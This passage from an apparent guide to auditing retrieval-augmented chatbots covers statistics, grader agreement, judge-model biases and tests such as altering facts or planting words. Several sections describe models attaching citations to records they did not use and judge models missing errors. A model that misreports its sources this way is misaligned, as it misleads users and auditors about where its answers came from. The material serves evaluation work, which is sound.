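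Clustering also makes the score less certain. The standard margin of error, calculated as if the 800 claims were independent, puts the supported share between about 96 and 98 percent. But if all 24 errors are in three answers, the auditor has in effect seen three failures in 100 questions, which is much weaker evidence.

Resampling whole questions deals with this. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps all its claims and their labels. The program computes the supported share for the draw and repeats the process several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95 percent of the results is the margin of error. With three wholly wrong answers, it runs from about 93 to 100 percent. It would be much narrower if the errors were spread thinly across the questions, because the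 method accounts for clustering.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) put 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer to six systems, three times each. Differences between questions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in accuracy scores. An auditor therefore learns far less from asking 50 questions three times than from asking 150 different questions.

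Repeating a question is still useful because a chatbot's answer can change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European title) and 2022 on others. An auditor who repeats a question should keep all its answers together when resampling. Answers to questions that depend on the same record should also stay together, since one bad transcription could affect them all.

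### How well human graders agree

All of this assumes that the labels are right. The usual check is to have two people label the same claims independently. When errors are rare, raw agreement can be high even if the two people disagree about most of the claims that either marked as errors. Suppose two of the port's archivists each label 200 claims, each marks 10 as unsupported, and they agree on 188, or 94 percent. Of the 16 claims that at least one of them marked as unsupported, both marked only four.

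Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 5 percent of claims at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time. The archivists' kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Medical experts don't always agree much more closely. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one model on 150 questions a patient might ask after surgery. Three clinical experts marked every answer correct or incorrect. Their agreement, measured by the version of kappa for three graders, was 0.62 for the untuned model, 0.68 with retrieval, 0.41 with fine-tuning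 and 0.45 with both. All three experts agreed about all four answers on only 93 of the 150 questions.

Prabha and colleagues think the tuned models' answers may be more nuanced, which leaves more room for interpretation. Kappa also tends to fall as errors become rarer, which is probably part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the versions with retrieval alone and fine-tuning alone had very different kappas despite almost the same accuracy, 91.3 and 92.7 percent. But the uncertainty ranges for those kappas overlap, so the difference between them may be partly chance.

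Training and good reference answers help graders agree. Vollmer and colleagues had three surgeons practise together on ten answers before grading alone, with the guideline's own answer beside each response. Their accuracy scores agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Yet when the same surgeons graded a later round, the average score for one guideline chatbot rose from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5. They still agreed closely, so their standards seem to have shifted together. An audit that compares releases should mix some old answers in with the new ones, so that a change in the graders isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

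Graders should also not know which release they are marking, but this is difficult to hide. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations from all the answers and asked the surgeons to guess which came from a system with access to the guideline. The surgeons guessed right 98.5 percent of the time.

Broadcasters have tried human grading on a much larger scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers were to 30 common news questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. They rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing, context and two other qualities as having no issues, some issues or significant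 issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Forty-five percent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had at least one issue of any size. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent.

Gemini's results show why an audit should score sources and facts separately. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the other three assistants. But excluding misquotations, only 14 percent of its answers had significant factual inaccuracies, the lowest share of the four, according to the counts in the appendix. Missing links counted as sourcing problems, so an assistant could get its facts right and still give the reader no way to check them.

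The 45 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because of how the answers were graded. Staff at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue that a journalist had reported, but the methodology describes no similar check on answers that journalists had passed. Checking only the reported issues would remove false alarms but not catch missed problems, which would lower the figure, if anything. On the other hand, the broadcasters aren't neutral, because they want AI companies to change how they use news. The methodology also doesn't mention having two journalists grade the same answer, and without that nobody can tell how much of the difference between countries comes from the graders.

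The study is also getting old, since the assistants answered in May and June 2025. The share of the BBC's answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51 percent in its first test, earlier that year, to 37 percent. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish research body presented a replication in January 2026 with results close to the international ones. There seems to have been no second international edition, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures that July. In any case, these assistants search the open web, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a chatbot with a closed collection would perform.

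Here too, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. A more recent test of seven chatbots on questions from American voters found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers and a clear error or misleading claim in 10.9 percent, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). At the port, the checker could give each unsupported claim a second mark for whether it would mislead a reader about something that matters. For example, a wrong load limit would matter to most users, while a wrong reopening year might not.

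### Judge models

Careful labelling by hand is slow, so many teams use a judge model, a language model that labels whether claims are supported. In the simplest setup, a model splits the answer into claims in response to one prompt. A second prompt contains a claim and some source text, and the model returns a label with a short reason. A program then counts the labels. This can cover thousands of claims overnight, far more than a group of archivists could.

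What the score measures depends on the source text in that prompt. In the studies by Prabha and colleagues and by Vollmer and colleagues, the judge model compared each answer with a reference answer prepared by experts and didn't read the original sources. This is reasonable when the reference is sound, but risky for a chatbot that experts also tune. If the port's retired inspectors wrote the reference answers, "mainly budget cuts" could get full marks even if nothing in the records supported it. For an audit of faithfulness, the judge model should get the text of the records, ideally from transcriptions checked against the page.

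Judge models also have biases. Vollmer and colleagues note that they tend to favour long answers, elaborate structure and apparent confidence. The bias towards confidence is worrying here because dropping "probably" makes an answer sound more confident. A judge model may also favour text from its own family of models. Small changes in the instructions also affect the results, as Li and colleagues found when they asked their judge model for only a label.

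An auditor can test for some of these biases. Vollmer and colleagues checked for a preference for longer answers and found no sign of one. Answers written with the guideline averaged 264 words, compared with 484 for those written without it, but scored higher. Adjusting for length reduced the guideline's advantage from 0.64 to 0.48 points out of 5.

Vollmer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge model, which came from a different developer than any of the systems it graded. It agreed well with the surgeons, and 95.7 percent of its scores were within one point of theirs. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means that both put the answers in exactly the same order. The model found hallucinations (invented or contradicted content) in 18.2 percent of answers, compared with 16.5 percent for the surgeons. The researchers caution that the surgeons could tell which answers came from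 systems with the guideline and may have favoured those answers, so a judge model that agrees with the surgeons may share their bias. The researchers give more weight to checks that need no judgement, such as whether the section an answer cites was among the passages the model received. The port could automate similar checks on whether a cited record exists and whether a quotation appears in it word for word.

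In the postoperative study, Prabha and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer's faithfulness to the reference from 1 to 5, and one clinician scored the same answers without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The correlation between the two sets of scores fell as the system gained retrieval and fine-tuning.

| Version | Judge's average | Clinician's average | Spread of the clinician's scores (standard deviation) | Rank correlation |
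|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Retrieval | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The judge model's correlation falls as the chatbot improves, but some of this drop may come from the way correlation works. The untuned model produced both very good and very bad answers, and two graders can easily agree on which is which. It also tried to answer all 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which it should have declined, and that probably gave both graders a block of obvious failures. The version with retrieval and fine-tuning declined all 30, and most of its answers scored near the top. When nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, small disagreements can reorder the whole list and lower the correlation, even if the judge model is exactly as good as before.

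Another possibility is that the remaining errors really are harder to see. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write like its experts, so a wrong answer may have the same careful tone as a right one. The averages can't rule this out. The judge's bias towards its own model family is a weaker explanation for the fall. The judge and all four versions were Gemini models, so such a bias could have raised every score, but it would explain the fall only if it grew with tuning.

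The study can't establish which explanation is right. It used only one clinician, so it's unknown how well a second would have agreed with the first on the best version. Hallucination scores also followed a different pattern, with the correlation lowest for fine-tuning alone (0.73) and higher for fine-tuning with retrieval (0.81). The evidence therefore doesn't show that every added component makes judging harder.

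The judge model and the clinician ranked the four versions in the same order, with averages at most a tenth of a point apart. A judge model could therefore be good enough to compare releases but unreliable at identifying which individual answers are wrong. At the port, it might correctly rate the fifth release as more faithful overall and still pass the answer about the inner piles.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

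An auditor can correct a judge model's total without knowing which of its labels are wrong. This requires two numbers, which come from claims that people have labelled as well. Let *s* be the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. If *r* is the true share of unsupported claims, the share *p* that the judge flags is

p = s·r + f·(1 − r)

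and solving for *r* gives

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the port's judge model flags 5 percent of claims, catching half of the unsupported ones and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 8 percent. Out of 10,000 claims, about 816 are unsupported. The judge catches 408 of them and adds 92 false alarms, which makes 500 flags. If each answer contains eight independent claims, an error rate of 5 percent would put at least one unsupported claim in about a third of answers, and a rate of 8 percent would do so in about half.

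The estimate is sensitive to both of the judge's error rates. If the judge catches 40 percent of unsupported claims instead of 50, the estimate rises from 8 to 10 percent. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of supported claims instead of 1, the estimate drops to about 4 percent, which can change the conclusion about the chatbot. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, the estimate is zero because every flag could be a false alarm.

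Someone has to read a random sample of the claims the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged. Checking only the flagged claims measures false alarms but not the errors the judge missed. In the port example, about one in 23 of the passed claims is unsupported, so a person who reads 230 of them will find around ten. An estimate based on ten errors is rough, and the auditor should carry that uncertainty into the final figure by resampling whole questions together with the human labels.

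If people check both flagged and passed claims in every release, the auditor can calculate the true rate of unsupported claims more directly. It is the share of claims flagged times the share of flags that hold up, plus the share passed times the share of passed claims that turn out to be unsupported. For the port, this is 0.05 × 0.816 + 0.95 × 0.043, which again comes to about 8 percent. The auditor doesn't have to assume that the judge performs as it did on an earlier release. Given the drop in the postoperative study, that assumption would be generous for a chatbot whose answers experts have just reworked.

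The auditor can also test the judge with planted errors, which takes little extra work. The auditor alters claims that people have confirmed, by deleting a "probably", changing a year or turning a request into a completed repair, and counts how many the judge flags. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this probably overstates the catch rate, but it still helps show which kinds of error the judge misses. If the judge catches nine out of ten wrong years but only two out of ten missing hedges, people should spend their reading time on the hedges.

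## Testing whether the cited record produced the answer

A claim can pass every check so far even if the chatbot didn't use the cited record to produce it. The port's original answer, "corroded piles", could be post-rationalization, meaning the chatbot made a lucky guess and then attached a matching citation.

Some systems are designed to choose their sources after writing the answer. *MegaMem* (2026), a search system for very large collections, fixes the answer before a separate module decides which of the retrieved documents support it. Without that module, the answers were just as good, but the average number of cited documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00. The module gives readers a shorter list to check, but it picks documents because they agree with the answer. Citations that a model writes along with its answer may reflect what it used, but Wallat and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed.

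Testing whether the cited record produced the answer matters more once experts have tuned the chatbot. An untuned model has probably never seen anything about Pier 4, so it has to use the records or guess. Tuning puts the retired inspectors' views into the instructions or the weights, which gives the model another source for the questions people ask most. If those views match the records, nobody notices that the chatbot is relying on them until an archivist corrects a misread date and the chatbot keeps giving the old one.

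Adding knowledge to a model's weights doesn't always make it less faithful to the records. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that doing so changed a model's answers, but that combining it with retrieved passages made the model follow the passages more closely. Presumably the added knowledge agreed with the passages, whereas an expert's comment may not agree with the records. To find out what a tuned chatbot relies on, an auditor has to change what the model reads and see whether the answer changes.

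### Withholding the record

The simplest test is to remove the cited record, keep everything else the same and ask the question again. A model that relied on the record should give a different answer or decline to answer.

If the auditor can read the model's probabilities, the test can also detect smaller effects. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula. Let *X* be the question, *Y* the original answer, *C* all the passages and *cᵢ* the one the auditor removes:

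sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

A large positive score means that the answer became much less likely without the passage.

An answer can stay the same in this test even if the model used the record, because another passage may contain the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long documents. Hiding every block of text that contains the key words can help, but it can also remove context that the model needs for other reasons. The study therefore counts how often hiding these blocks changes answers to control questions, for which there is no second copy to hide.

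A model that can answer from memory may still have used the record. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found 220 claims that a model with about 7 billion parameters could produce without any passages. When they changed what the passages said, the model followed the changed version for 191 of those claims. So if a model gives the same answer when the record is withheld, that shows it can answer without the record, but not that it ignored the record when it had it.

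If the answer disappears when the cited record is removed, that doesn't prove the record produced it. Many chatbots have instructions to decline when the passages they receive don't contain the answer. Such a chatbot may decline without the record even if it based the original answer on its training and needed the record only as something to cite.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well withholding passages reveals whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen memory claim looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages 64 times for each claim, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

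### Changing a fact in the record

A better test is to change a fact in the record so that it no longer matches what the model memorized. For instance, the auditor changes a year from 1987 to 1984 and asks the question again. If the chatbot answers 1984, it used the record. If it still answers 1987, the year came from somewhere else, provided the auditor changed every copy the model could read.

Abbas and colleagues ran this test on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and one version of Meta's Llama, using 800 questions. They replaced a value, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages and discarded answers that contained neither the old value nor the new one. The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent for the largest, and was 15.7 percent for Llama. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 percent of the claims from memory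 had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also ran software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it separated the two groups no better than chance. They conclude that support checks can't detect this failure because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their experiment they had replaced the value everywhere, so the cited passages contradicted the claims made from memory. A careful reader would have noticed the contradiction. The result therefore shows mainly that this software overlooks changed years, a weakness it shares with similarity scores.

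The result can depend heavily on how the auditor edits the record. Abbas and colleagues at first did not change the passage titles, so a model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" above a text that now gave 2029. A model that took 2016 from the title was using the passages, but the test counted it as answering from memory. Changing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question itself gave the value, roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

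Larger changes also raise the memory rate. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6 percent when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may use a passage and still fail to repeat an absurd date, so small, believable changes are safer. Even so, in about a quarter of cases the largest Qwen model gave the passage's value along with the one from memory and a warning that the source looked wrong. This is a good answer for an archive, and an auditor should count it separately.

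The chatbot's instructions can affect the answer more than the edit does. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested fifteen systems on questions that each system could answer correctly without documents. They changed one statement in the evidence to support a particular wrong answer, then counted how often the system adopted it. Some prompts told the model to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken, and others let it rely on what it already knew. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20 percent of the time when told to put the documents first and 8 percent when allowed to rely on its own knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 16 and 6 percent of the time.

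Even the strict figures are low compared with those of Abbas and colleagues, whose models followed the changed passages in at least 84 percent of the cases they could decide. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues changed only one statement, so the rest of the evidence could still point to the original answer. They also kept only questions the model could already answer, and counted the model as not misled unless its answer was clearly the planted one.

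Position also had an effect. Averaged over all the systems, a false statement misled them most often when it was near the end of the text. An auditor comparing two releases should therefore make the same change in the same place in both. The auditor should also leave each release's own instructions as they are, so that the result describes the whole release and not just the model.

Using two altered copies can make the test more convincing. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which studies how to store documents in small additions to a model's weights, uses two versions of a passage that differ only in the invented value given for one fact. The question stays the same. If the answer changes with the version, the fact must have come from the document, because the model can't have learned either value in training.

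### Swapping in another record

The auditor can also replace the cited record with a different one, which keeps the number of passages the same and makes the prompt look more normal than withholding does. At the port, the auditor could replace the Pier 4 report with one that finds sound piles under Pier 6. A chatbot that relies on the records should then say that it can't find the reason for the closure. If it still answers "corroded piles" and cites the Pier 6 report, it has cited a record that plainly doesn't support its answer.

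Replacing the cited record with another report on a pier with corroded piles would make the old answer look supported, while a page about harbour lighting might make the model decline simply because the page looks out of place. As with withholding the record, the right answer may still be in another passage, or the model may answer from memory only because the record is missing.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to tell whether an answer came from memory or from a passage. When the researchers paired facts that a model knew with unrelated passages, the classifier attributed 92 percent of the answers to memory. But when either memory or a relevant passage was enough to answer the question, models used the passage 87.1 percent of the time. So a model that answers from memory after a swap may well have used the correct record before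 the swap. The classifiers also did worse when the words of the answer appeared in an unrelated passage. The planting test exploits a similar weakness in how models choose citations.

### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

Wallat and colleagues invented the planting test to look for post-rationalization. They had a model answer a question with citations, copied a few words from one of its statements into a document it hadn't cited for that statement, and asked again. The added words were usually a short name or phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", which added no information. A model that cites what it used should keep its original citation, so one that now cites the altered document is probably matching words.

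The model tested was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter system from the Canadian company Cohere, trained to answer from documents. It cited the altered document 57 percent of the time when that document was relevant but previously uncited, 55 percent when the answer had already cited it for something else, and 12 percent when it was a random document. The paper concludes that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful. That goes further than the experiment supports, because the test measured how often planted words led the model to cite a document, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

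In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. The model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words, so they ran the same prompt without them and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted any citation of the altered passage, planting seemed to work 79 to 90 percent of the time. But the model cited those passages 100 percent of the time without planting, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited, so the attributable rate was negative on all four sets of questions. The control rate was 0.2 percent for passages from an unrelated question. It was zero by design for relevant but uncited passages, since removing the planted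 words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

That last case was their main test. They gave each model five passages and required exactly one citation per sentence. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the answer and added them to the end of an uncited passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead.

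Khan and Bhuyan tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three search agents that other teams had made from it (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search). Those teams trained the agents with reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the planted words.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
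|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's rates range from 2.9 to 14.8 percent. Khan and Bhuyan's figure of "roughly one in seven" for Wikipedia fits two of the three sets, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. Rewarding correct answers brought no measurable improvement. The only difference that was clearly more than chance was a 3-point rise for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements.

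This makes sense, because the reward depended on the answer and not on which passage the model cited. An institution that tunes its chatbot on experts' ratings of answers could easily leave citations out of the reward too. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches, and this test made them answer from five fixed passages, so they might cite differently in normal use.

### Why the two studies disagree

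The two studies' main figures, 57 and 14 percent, both come from the Natural Questions dataset. The control doesn't explain the gap, since it subtracts nothing in the main test. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Dividing by all cases would lower the 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent, which is still far above 14.

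The rules for citations probably explain more. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so their model had to give up a good citation to cite the altered document. Command R+ also writes the answer without citations before producing a version with them, which makes it more likely to choose citations by matching words. The models and the choice of planted words differed too, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

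The results of both studies could also have a more innocent explanation. After planting, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it could simply be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check their flagged cases by hand. They also always planted the words at the end, and that position could have helped.

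More importantly, planting shows how a model chooses its citations, not where it found the answer. The model in the Joker example may have read the right answer in the Ledger passage and then cited the wrong passage, so its answer could still depend on the records. The altered-fact test is more useful for a tuned chatbot because it shows whether the answer itself depends on the record's contents.

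### Collections that contradict themselves

The tests so far change one passage at a time, but González and Díaz (2026) altered whole collections in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. The first collection held five clean documents on subjects such as physics and history. The second added five copies with false values, the third contained badly damaged versions, and the fourth combined all of these. They ran the same 25 questions against each collection. Their framework scores the collection, the search results and the answer separately.

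The collection with the false copies had the highest average search similarity but the lowest average score for agreement between the answers and the retrieved passages. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for the clean collection. Like the port's two notes on the Pier 2 load limit, the contradictory passages looked equally relevant to the search. In several cases the chatbot answered correctly even though the passages disagreed. For example, it gave the correct speed of light although one passage put it at about 250,000 kilometres per second.

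An auditor would want to know about that conflict, but the framework doesn't show where the correct answer came from. Most language models can give the speed of light without any documents. The evidence is also thin. The researchers ran each question once per collection, and one person checked the answers against the reference answers. The same model wrote and judged the answers, and the researchers work for the company whose platform they used.

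The framework could still help prepare an altered-fact test. It extracts facts from every document and groups those about the same thing, so the port could use it to find other records that give a reason for the Pier 4 closure. It wouldn't find them all, since the extraction step recovered 34 of the 40 facts that the researchers looked for in the clean collection.

### Signals inside the model

Another approach looks at the numbers a model computes while it writes. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average these numbers over the most important words of the answer to get a list *a*. They convert the retrieved evidence into a list *d* of the same length and calculate the distance between the two:

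D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d))

The researchers use 200 examples to estimate Σ, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. If *D* is above a cut-off, the program flags the answer as possibly unsupported.

On biomedical questions with a Llama model, the method had an AUROC of 0.942, close to the 0.948 of a GPT-4o judge. It took less than a millisecond per answer, compared with about five seconds for the judge. Partially supported answers were harder to distinguish from faithful ones, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86 on questions that need two documents. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't provide, and the researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

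*LatentAudit* also measures how close an answer is to the evidence, not whether the evidence caused it. The researchers created failure cases by altering, swapping or removing evidence so that the answers no longer matched it. An answer from the model's memory that happens to agree with the record would probably look faithful.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether the probabilities a model gives to its words show that a claim came from the model's memory rather than from the passages it was given. Those probabilities weren't useful while the passages were in the prompt. Comparing the probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But even at its best, this comparison flagged more claims that had come from the passages than claims that hadn't. It mostly detects what the model already knew, whether or not the model used that knowledge.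 They didn't test the kind of internal numbers that *LatentAudit* uses, so a better signal may exist.

### Pier 4 on a copy of the archive

The port can run the withholding and altered-fact tests without seeing inside the model. It should run them only on a separate copy of the archive, with its own search index. Changing the live archive, even for an hour, could give a user a false answer or leave a false record in a backup. The port should also keep the test questions and answers out of the logs that developers use for tuning.

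The auditor sets up two versions of the chatbot on the copy: the first release and the latest, which has had five rounds of tuning. The auditor asks each version "Why did Pier 4 close in 1987?" 20 times, then withholds the inspection report and asks again. Finally, the auditor puts the report back, changes "Outer piles badly corroded" to "Outer piles badly cracked", and makes the same change in any summary or catalogue entry. Cracked piles are a believable reason to close a pier, and the rest of the report still makes sense.

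Suppose these are the results:

| Change to the copy | First release | Latest release |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Corroded piles" 20 times | "Mainly budget cuts" 20 times |
| Report withheld | Declines 16 times, "corroded piles" 4 times | "Mainly budget cuts" 20 times |
| "Corroded" changed to "cracked" | "Cracked piles" 19 times, "corroded piles" once | "Mainly budget cuts" 20 times |

The first release can guess corrosion without the report, as the four answers in the second row show. It probably wasn't guessing when it had the report, though, because its answer almost always changed when the report did (last row). An auditor who had only withheld the report might have suspected that it was guessing in both cases.

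The latest release gives the same answer whatever the report says, so the report did not produce it, despite the citation. The experts' comments are the obvious explanation, but another record could be responsible. The 1986 minutes record that the port postponed the repairs, and a model might have interpreted that as a shortage of money. The auditor should withhold the minutes as well, then remove any instruction about Pier 4 that the developers added during tuning. If the answer goes back to "corroded piles" only after the instruction is removed, the instruction was the source. If the answer is still "mainly budget cuts" after both changes, the auditor should next check the model's weights and any expert-written answers that the developers added to the search index.

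Before trusting the test result, the auditor should check the logs to confirm that the altered record reached the model in the same position as the original. Changing a word can lower a record in the search results, and then the test can't show whether the model would have followed the record.

One question is also weak evidence about the other 40,000 records. To estimate how often answers ignore their records, the port would need to alter facts behind many questions and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions. It should repeat the test after every tuning round, since some training makes a model respond less to changed evidence. Dates and quantities are the easiest facts to alter and score. Causes take more work, but the retired inspectors are most likely to have their own opinions about them.

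## How expert feedback changes the system

The tests on the port's copy of its archive can tie "mainly budget cuts" to the inspectors' feedback. The auditor also needs to know how the remark got into the system and which other answers it changed. Both depend on what the developers did with the remark, and they can act on a comment in six main ways.

| Route | What the system stores | Answers that can change | How to undo it | Trace for an auditor |
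|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a transcription or catalogue entry | New text for one record | Those that use the record | Restore the earlier text | Earlier versions and the page itself |
| Changing search settings | A filter, a weight or a retrained search model | Potentially all | Restore the old settings | A settings history |
| Editing instructions or example answers | Text that goes into every prompt | Potentially all | Restore the old text | Dated copies of the text |
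| Adding an approved answer | A question and its answer | That question and similar ones | Delete the entry | The entry and its author |
| Fine-tuning on expert-written answers | Changed model weights | Potentially all | Return to the earlier weights | The training examples and both sets of weights |
| Training on expert preferences | Changed model weights | Potentially all | Return to the earlier weights | The experts' choices, often without reasons |

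Most of these traces exist only if someone decides to keep them.

### Corrections to the records

Correcting a transcription usually has the narrowest effect, and anyone can check the change against the page. At the Roosevelt library, a curator corrects the text with the page image open next to it, and the software can show the original and edited versions side by side. Curators can't overwrite the catalogue data that came with a record, such as its collection and rights.

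An outdated record needs different treatment, because its transcription may be perfect. *Integrating a Knowledge-Grounded RAG Chatbot for Multi-Tenant Industrial Machinery Troubleshooting* (De Silva, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers from machine manuals. When an expert corrects a value, the system leaves the old text in place and adds a marked correction below it. It also stores the correction as a separate entry, which the search retrieves with top priority.

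To test expert corrections, De Silva put wrong values for six specifications into the index and then submitted the right ones as corrections. The chatbot gave the corrected value for all six, and its answers to 24 other questions stayed correct. But every correction restored the value in the manuals. A mistaken correction would presumably have changed the chatbot's answer just as well. De Silva also didn't test what happens when two experts disagree.

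### Search settings

An expert's complaint about one answer may lead to a change in the search that affects hundreds of others. De Silva's manuals covered three cutting machines that share terms such as "repeatability" but have different values for them. The chatbot answered all 45 test questions correctly when a filter limited the search to the right machine's manual. Without the filter, it answered 35 correctly, and some of its wrong answers were fluent and technically plausible.

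Developers can also train the search model on questions that experts have matched with documents. This change is harder to inspect than a filter because it is stored in the model's weights. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of training for a personnel chatbot at the software company SAP. The trained search model put the right article first for 22 percent of questions, compared with 11 percent for an untrained one. Both figures are low partly because the collection contained many near-identical versions of the same article.

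The researchers think the trained search did better partly because it favoured whichever version was most common in the training data. In an archive, the most common version of a rule could easily be an outdated one. An auditor can find such a preference only by running the same searches on the old and new releases and comparing the results.

### Instructions and examples

At SAP, personnel experts reviewed 10 to 100 sample answers at a time, and the developers addressed the main complaints in the next version of the instructions. The final version has nine numbered rules, including a 150-word limit on answers and a ban on making up responses.

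Three of the nine rules call for brevity in slightly different words. The repetition may be left over from several rounds of comments, but the finished text doesn't show which comment led to which rule. The 150-word limit applies to every question, including those the experts never looked at. If a policy has many exceptions, an answer within the limit may have to leave some out.

Keeping old versions of the instructions helps, but it may not explain the changes. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 204 short notes that programmers attached when saving changes to prompts. The notes that the researchers classed as general rather than specific gave little information about the purpose of the change. An auditor who finds "improve prompt" in the history knows when the text changed but not which expert asked for it.

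Judging by what Wang and colleagues describe, the Roosevelt library tracks its transcriptions much better than its instructions. The instructions for the museum's talking Roosevelt figure cover his voice and vocabulary, how he handles contested history, and factual honesty. They also include a few sample exchanges, which set his tone more reliably than abstract rules about style. Because staff often need to adjust tone and policy on site, curators can override the instructions while the system is running, without a programmer. The software saves the overrides to a file and applies them to sessions that start afterwards.

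Wang and colleagues mention no version history for that file, so the library may not be able to find out what instructions the figure had last month, even though it can trace who changed a single word in a letter. The exhibit's logs could fill part of the gap because they include what the model received and wrote, but the library deletes them within 30 days. The library could save a dated copy of the instructions at every change without keeping anything a visitor said.

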